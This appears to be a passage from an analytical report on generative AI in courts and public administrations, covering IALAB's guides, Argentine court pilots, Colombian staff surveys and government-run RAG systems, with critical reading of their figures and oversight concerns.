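Later work on courts supports most of Le Fevre Cervini's conditions. *Inteligencia Artificial en los Poderes Judiciales de las Americas* (2025), from the Justice Studies Center of the Americas (CEJA), begins its guidelines with identifying the problem to solve, much like his advice that an organisation examine itself first. The centre also discusses tools that generate the content of rulings, outputs that no person supervises, and uses that replace the judge's will. In 2021, when Prometea was the leading example, the main worry was that a tired official would approve a draft based on old cases. His demand for human control is more urgent now that a tool can compose a new ruling on any subject.

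CIPPEC, an Argentine think tank, came to much the same view of data. Its *IA en el sistema judicial* (April 2026) starts from the premise that innovation in justice begins with rules, data, skills and supervision, not with the algorithm. Its *Gobernar la inteligencia artificial en la Justicia* (June 2026) describes how far Argentine courts still are from this. They publish little information, standardise little of their data and exchange it poorly between systems, and public trust is low. AI is spreading in the courts anyway, often faster than they can learn to supervise and evaluate it.

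This partly corrects the 2021 article. Le Fevre Cervini wrote as though poor data would hold automation back. It probably did for a system like Prometea, but it has not stopped Argentine courts from adopting AI nearly a decade after IALAB built that system. Evidently, courts can use AI without good data governance, but they can't use it well.

CIPPEC also asks for things missing from his five lessons: a clearly designated institution in charge, criteria for removing personal details from documents, a ranking of uses by risk, and pilots small enough to evaluate. With the ranking, a court would not treat a program that sorts incoming mail like one that proposes rulings. Evaluating a pilot of the traffic tool would have meant counting the broken links it missed.

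## Language models in public institutions, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Prometea, which could do only the tasks its developers had prepared it for, ChatGPT could attempt almost anything that involved text, and a court clerk needed only a browser to try it. OpenAI opened it to the public in late 2022, and IALAB responded in March 2023 with *ChatGPT vs GPT-4*, a comparison of the two language models. Le Fevre Cervini directed the comparison with Corvalán and other colleagues, so its conclusions are the group's and not his alone.

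### What "imperfect by design" means

IALAB later described the research in a guide for courts, *Guía de directrices para el uso de ChatGPT e IA generativa*, by Corvalán, Sánchez Caparrós and colleagues. According to the guide, the team ran various tests on the two models to explore their possibilities and inherent limits, and hoped to steer readers towards more suitable uses. GPT-4 came out in the same month as the report, so the team can hardly have had more than a few weeks with it.

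The guide explains its subtitle, "¿Imperfecto por diseño?", as a reference to companies releasing these models knowing that they are defective, so that society can adapt to the product, rather than to faults added on purpose. It adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged as much and that IALAB's own tests confirmed the defects.

The guide also cites the report on training. People reward or penalise a model's answers and the model adjusts to their ratings, so it also picks up their subjective preferences. This is more literally "by design", because the method depends on human judgement.

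Early release is the more serious concern for a public office. A company can let its customers find the faults, but people who depend on a public office's decisions, such as a family waiting for a housing ruling, never agreed to help test the system.

The guide warns that models sometimes give false answers in a confident, expert tone, repeat prejudices from their training data, and make assumptions about facts. It also says that they fail fairly often at logical reasoning, are very sensitive to small changes in wording, explain too much, and in some cases have no information about events after a certain date.

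This was a fair description in 2023. Since then, models have become far better at reasoning, and many products can search the web, which largely removes the problem of the cut-off date. Test results from March 2023 are a poor guide to what models can do now. But models still give false answers in a confident tone, and these may be harder to notice when most other answers are right.

The report is the last known text on AI in government with Le Fevre Cervini's name on it, so his view of today's language models is not known.

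### Why a language model is a different problem

A language model works on text in small pieces called tokens, which may be words or parts of words. It calculates how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far, adds one, and repeats. Nothing in this procedure requires the result to be true. A model asked for a legal precedent may produce a case name, a court and a year that look right because they follow the form of real citations.

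Prometea makes a different kind of mistake. It may match a housing case with the wrong earlier file, but that file exists, so an official can open it and see the mistake.

The guide's example of an invented precedent is *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case in which an experienced lawyer relied on ChatGPT and cited several rulings that did not exist. A federal judge in Texas then required lawyers to declare either that AI had not drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked the parts it had drafted.

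Even a low rate of invented citations matters in a long document. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 2% of its citations wrong and a draft contains ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so nearly one draft in five would contain at least one bad citation.

Confidentiality is a second problem. A clerk who pastes a custody file into a commercial chatbot sends it to an outside company whose terms the court may never have negotiated. Removing the names takes time and may not be enough, since in a small town a person's job may be enough to identify them.

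A court has to decide to install a system like Prometea and can set conditions when it does, but staff can start using ChatGPT on their own. Their superiors may not know which letters or rulings began as its drafts. This weakens the human oversight that Le Fevre Cervini called for in 2021, because nobody can stop a tool or check its results without knowing it is in use.

Language models' answers are also hard to explain. Corvalán had defended Prometea by saying it contained no "black boxes", but he and his co-authors wrote in the guide that language models make the black-box problem worse. Outsiders do not know what data a company used for training or what restrictions it added afterwards, and nobody can follow the steps from question to answer. They concluded that where the law requires reasons for a decision, a court may use such a model as an assistant but may not delegate the decision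 to it.

### IALAB's guide for courts

Le Fevre Cervini is not among the guide's authors. Juan Gustavo Corvalán and Mariana Sánchez Caparrós directed it, and IALAB published it in late 2023 as a first version open to comments. It rests on five postulates:

1. Courts should train their staff continually as the technology changes.
2. They should use it responsibly, by reducing the known risks.
3. A person should exercise control before and after the model's work, and nobody may delegate a decision to it.
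4. Users should understand the model's limits, including its inventions and biases.
5. Courts should assess the impact for each area of use.

The more specific directives are for staff to protect confidential information in anything they enter, treat every output as a draft, and revise it by hand. *Directrices de IA generativa y ChatGPT en la Justicia* (Corvalán, Sánchez Caparrós et al., 2024) summarizes all this, and the judiciary of Tierra del Fuego put the summary on its website.

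The ban on delegating decisions is clear, but the guide's list of possible uses makes it harder to apply. The list includes translation and answering emails, but also drafting rulings, weighing the legal principles that apply to a specific case, and assessing whether certain claims should succeed. If a judge asks a model whether a claim should succeed and then agrees with the answer, the judge has formally decided the case, but no one can tell afterwards whether the judge would have reached the same result alone. According to the guide, courts would need to discard some uses, and assessing claims seems a good candidate.

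### The Argentine pilot

IALAB and JUFEJUS, the federal board of Argentina's provincial high courts, then tested the tools in working courts. They began with 29 tests by teams of judges and officials from six provinces and the City of Buenos Aires. UBA IALAB's *Resultados Preliminares del Programa Piloto de Uso Estratégico y Responsable de IA* reports efficiency gains of 77% for highly complex tasks, 38% for moderately complex ones and 28% for simple ones. In one test, finding the grounds of a constitutional appeal took two and a half minutes instead of about 25.

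Someone who needs 25 minutes to find those grounds by hand cannot check them properly in two and a half minutes, so that figure probably leaves out most of the checking. The omission matters most for complex tasks. A 77% saving would cut an hour's work to about 14 minutes, but half an hour of checking would raise the total to 44. The saving would then be about 27%, roughly what the teams reported for simple tasks.

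A larger pilot, which Mendoza's judiciary helped to organise through its innovation laboratory, later covered courts throughout Argentina, from first instance to the provincial high courts. Volunteers recorded their prompts and the tools' responses, and rated each result from 1 to 5 for quality and for time saved. They logged 2,845 interactions in 1,007 spreadsheets.

| Tool | Time saved | Quality |
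|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.30 | 3.78 |
| Copilot | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| Gemini | 3.97 | 3.33 |
| Others | 4.02 | 3.79 |

UBA IALAB called the ratings highly positive and reported an average above 4 for every task. That can only apply to speed, since no tool averaged 4 or higher for quality. Every tool scored better for speed than for quality.

The averages also mix old and new model versions. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Ultra, the newest in the pilot, did best on both measures, which supports treating the 2023 comparison as evidence about the models available that year.

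These ratings are users' impressions, and a volunteer who overlooks an invented precedent may give the answer a 5. The comments are more informative. Volunteers reported misread legal documents and imprecise answers to specialised questions, and several said that the time saved depended on how much they had to verify. This supports the warning about confident false answers. The ratings cannot show whether the tools were biased, because detecting bias usually requires comparing many cases.

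Drafting made up 30.7% of the use, analysis 17.3% and searching for information 11.7%. At second instance and in the provincial high courts, only about 3% of the use involved weighing or assessment, the tasks closest to deciding a case. But drafting can also affect the decision, because a judge can adopt the view in a fluent draft before forming their own. At the appeal stage, drafting rulings was the most common task, with 43% of the use.

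The pilot also complicates Le Fevre Cervini's advice that staff need new skills. Volunteers liked being able to use the tools without much training, whereas in the earlier tests, results had depended heavily on the user's skill. Both can be true, because recognising a bad answer takes much more training than getting an answer.

Confidentiality remained a practical obstacle. In the earlier tests, staff had to remove personal details to protect third parties, especially when a tool's privacy terms could not be negotiated. IALAB next planned a model regulation for courts to adopt and a new guide that would also cover AI agents.

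### Colombian court staff

The pilot's participants were volunteers encouraged by an organiser. The best evidence of ordinary use comes from three surveys of Colombian judicial staff between February and July 2024. In *Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, Gutiérrez and Peralta (2025) analysed answers from 1,391 people at the start of a course on AI, 824 at its end, and 3,152 in a separate survey by the judiciary's governing council. Both work at the Universidad de los Andes, which offered the course jointly with the judiciary's training school.

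About a third of respondents had used AI tools in their work, though only 10.5% of those starting the course used them daily or weekly. The most common use was searching for case law (59%), followed by searching for legislation (about half). An invented source does the most damage in these tasks, although it is fairly easy to discover if somebody looks it up.

Between 79% and 85% used free versions. Most respondents also saw drawbacks to using generative AI in the courts, and their main concern, at 76% to 82%, was protecting confidentiality and personal data. Many were apparently using the kind of service they worried about, presumably because their court offered nothing else.

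Two thirds of respondents named the lack of institutional guidelines as a barrier. Where staff had no rules to follow, it would be unfair to call their use unauthorised. Between 75% and 88% of respondents thought that binding rules were necessary for judicial staff.

Training was an even greater need. About 91% of respondents had received no formal training in AI, and 93% thought it necessary, which strongly supports Le Fevre Cervini's lesson about skills. The answers also cast doubt on the resistance to change that CAF's abstract of his 2022 report listed as an obstacle, since 85% of those who had never used AI wanted to. But many respondents had chosen to take a course on AI, so they were probably keener than their colleagues.

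Gutiérrez and Peralta also report that use of generative AI rose from 26% at the start of the course to 44% at the end, and that awareness of ethical risks rose by 12 percentage points. Some of the rise in use probably comes from less interested people dropping out. The first survey had 1,391 respondents and the second had 824, so the number of users was almost the same in both, at about 362 and 363. If everyone who dropped out was a non-user, the course could have produced no new users, though that is an extreme assumption. The same departures could explain part of the rise in awareness. The two researchers write cautiously of a correlation between the course and greater use, but they also suggest that training itself increases responsible use and raises awareness of ethical risks.

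### Europe, and systems that governments run themselves

Brizuela, Combetto and colleagues (2025), in a publication for the European Commission, named human oversight, accountability and data protection among the main challenges European administrations face in regulating AI. The Joint Research Centre's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026) described civil servants who use generative AI every day to draft emails and summarise reports, while most of their employers are still working out how to manage it.

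*The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations*, by Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues (2026), draws on 31 interviews, which can show how people use a tool but not how many people use it. Researchers were to present the findings in Living-in.EU's *Public Sector Tech Watch webinar series* (2026). The notice for the series mentions secure environments, guidelines and training, but describes these efforts as fragmented.

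A government can address the confidentiality problem by running the model itself. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) argues for this approach based on work with ARTE, the Portuguese agency responsible for the national services portal and its chatbot.

*Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) describes a citizen-service system in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala that uses open-source software on the state's own infrastructure. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents, and the model then writes its answer from them. The system also checks numbers using fixed rules, so a citizen who asks about a fee does not have to rely on plausible text generated by the model.

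Cruz Degante designed the system and led its evaluation, the same conflict of interest that weakened the figures for Prometea, but he did more to limit it. Two analysts who had not helped develop the system ran four blind audits of the working service, covering 380 items in all. He published their results and the program that calculates his other scores.

This kind of system keeps citizens' data under the state's control and makes invented answers less likely. Employees can still use a free chatbot instead, and are more likely to do so if the official tool is slower or worse.
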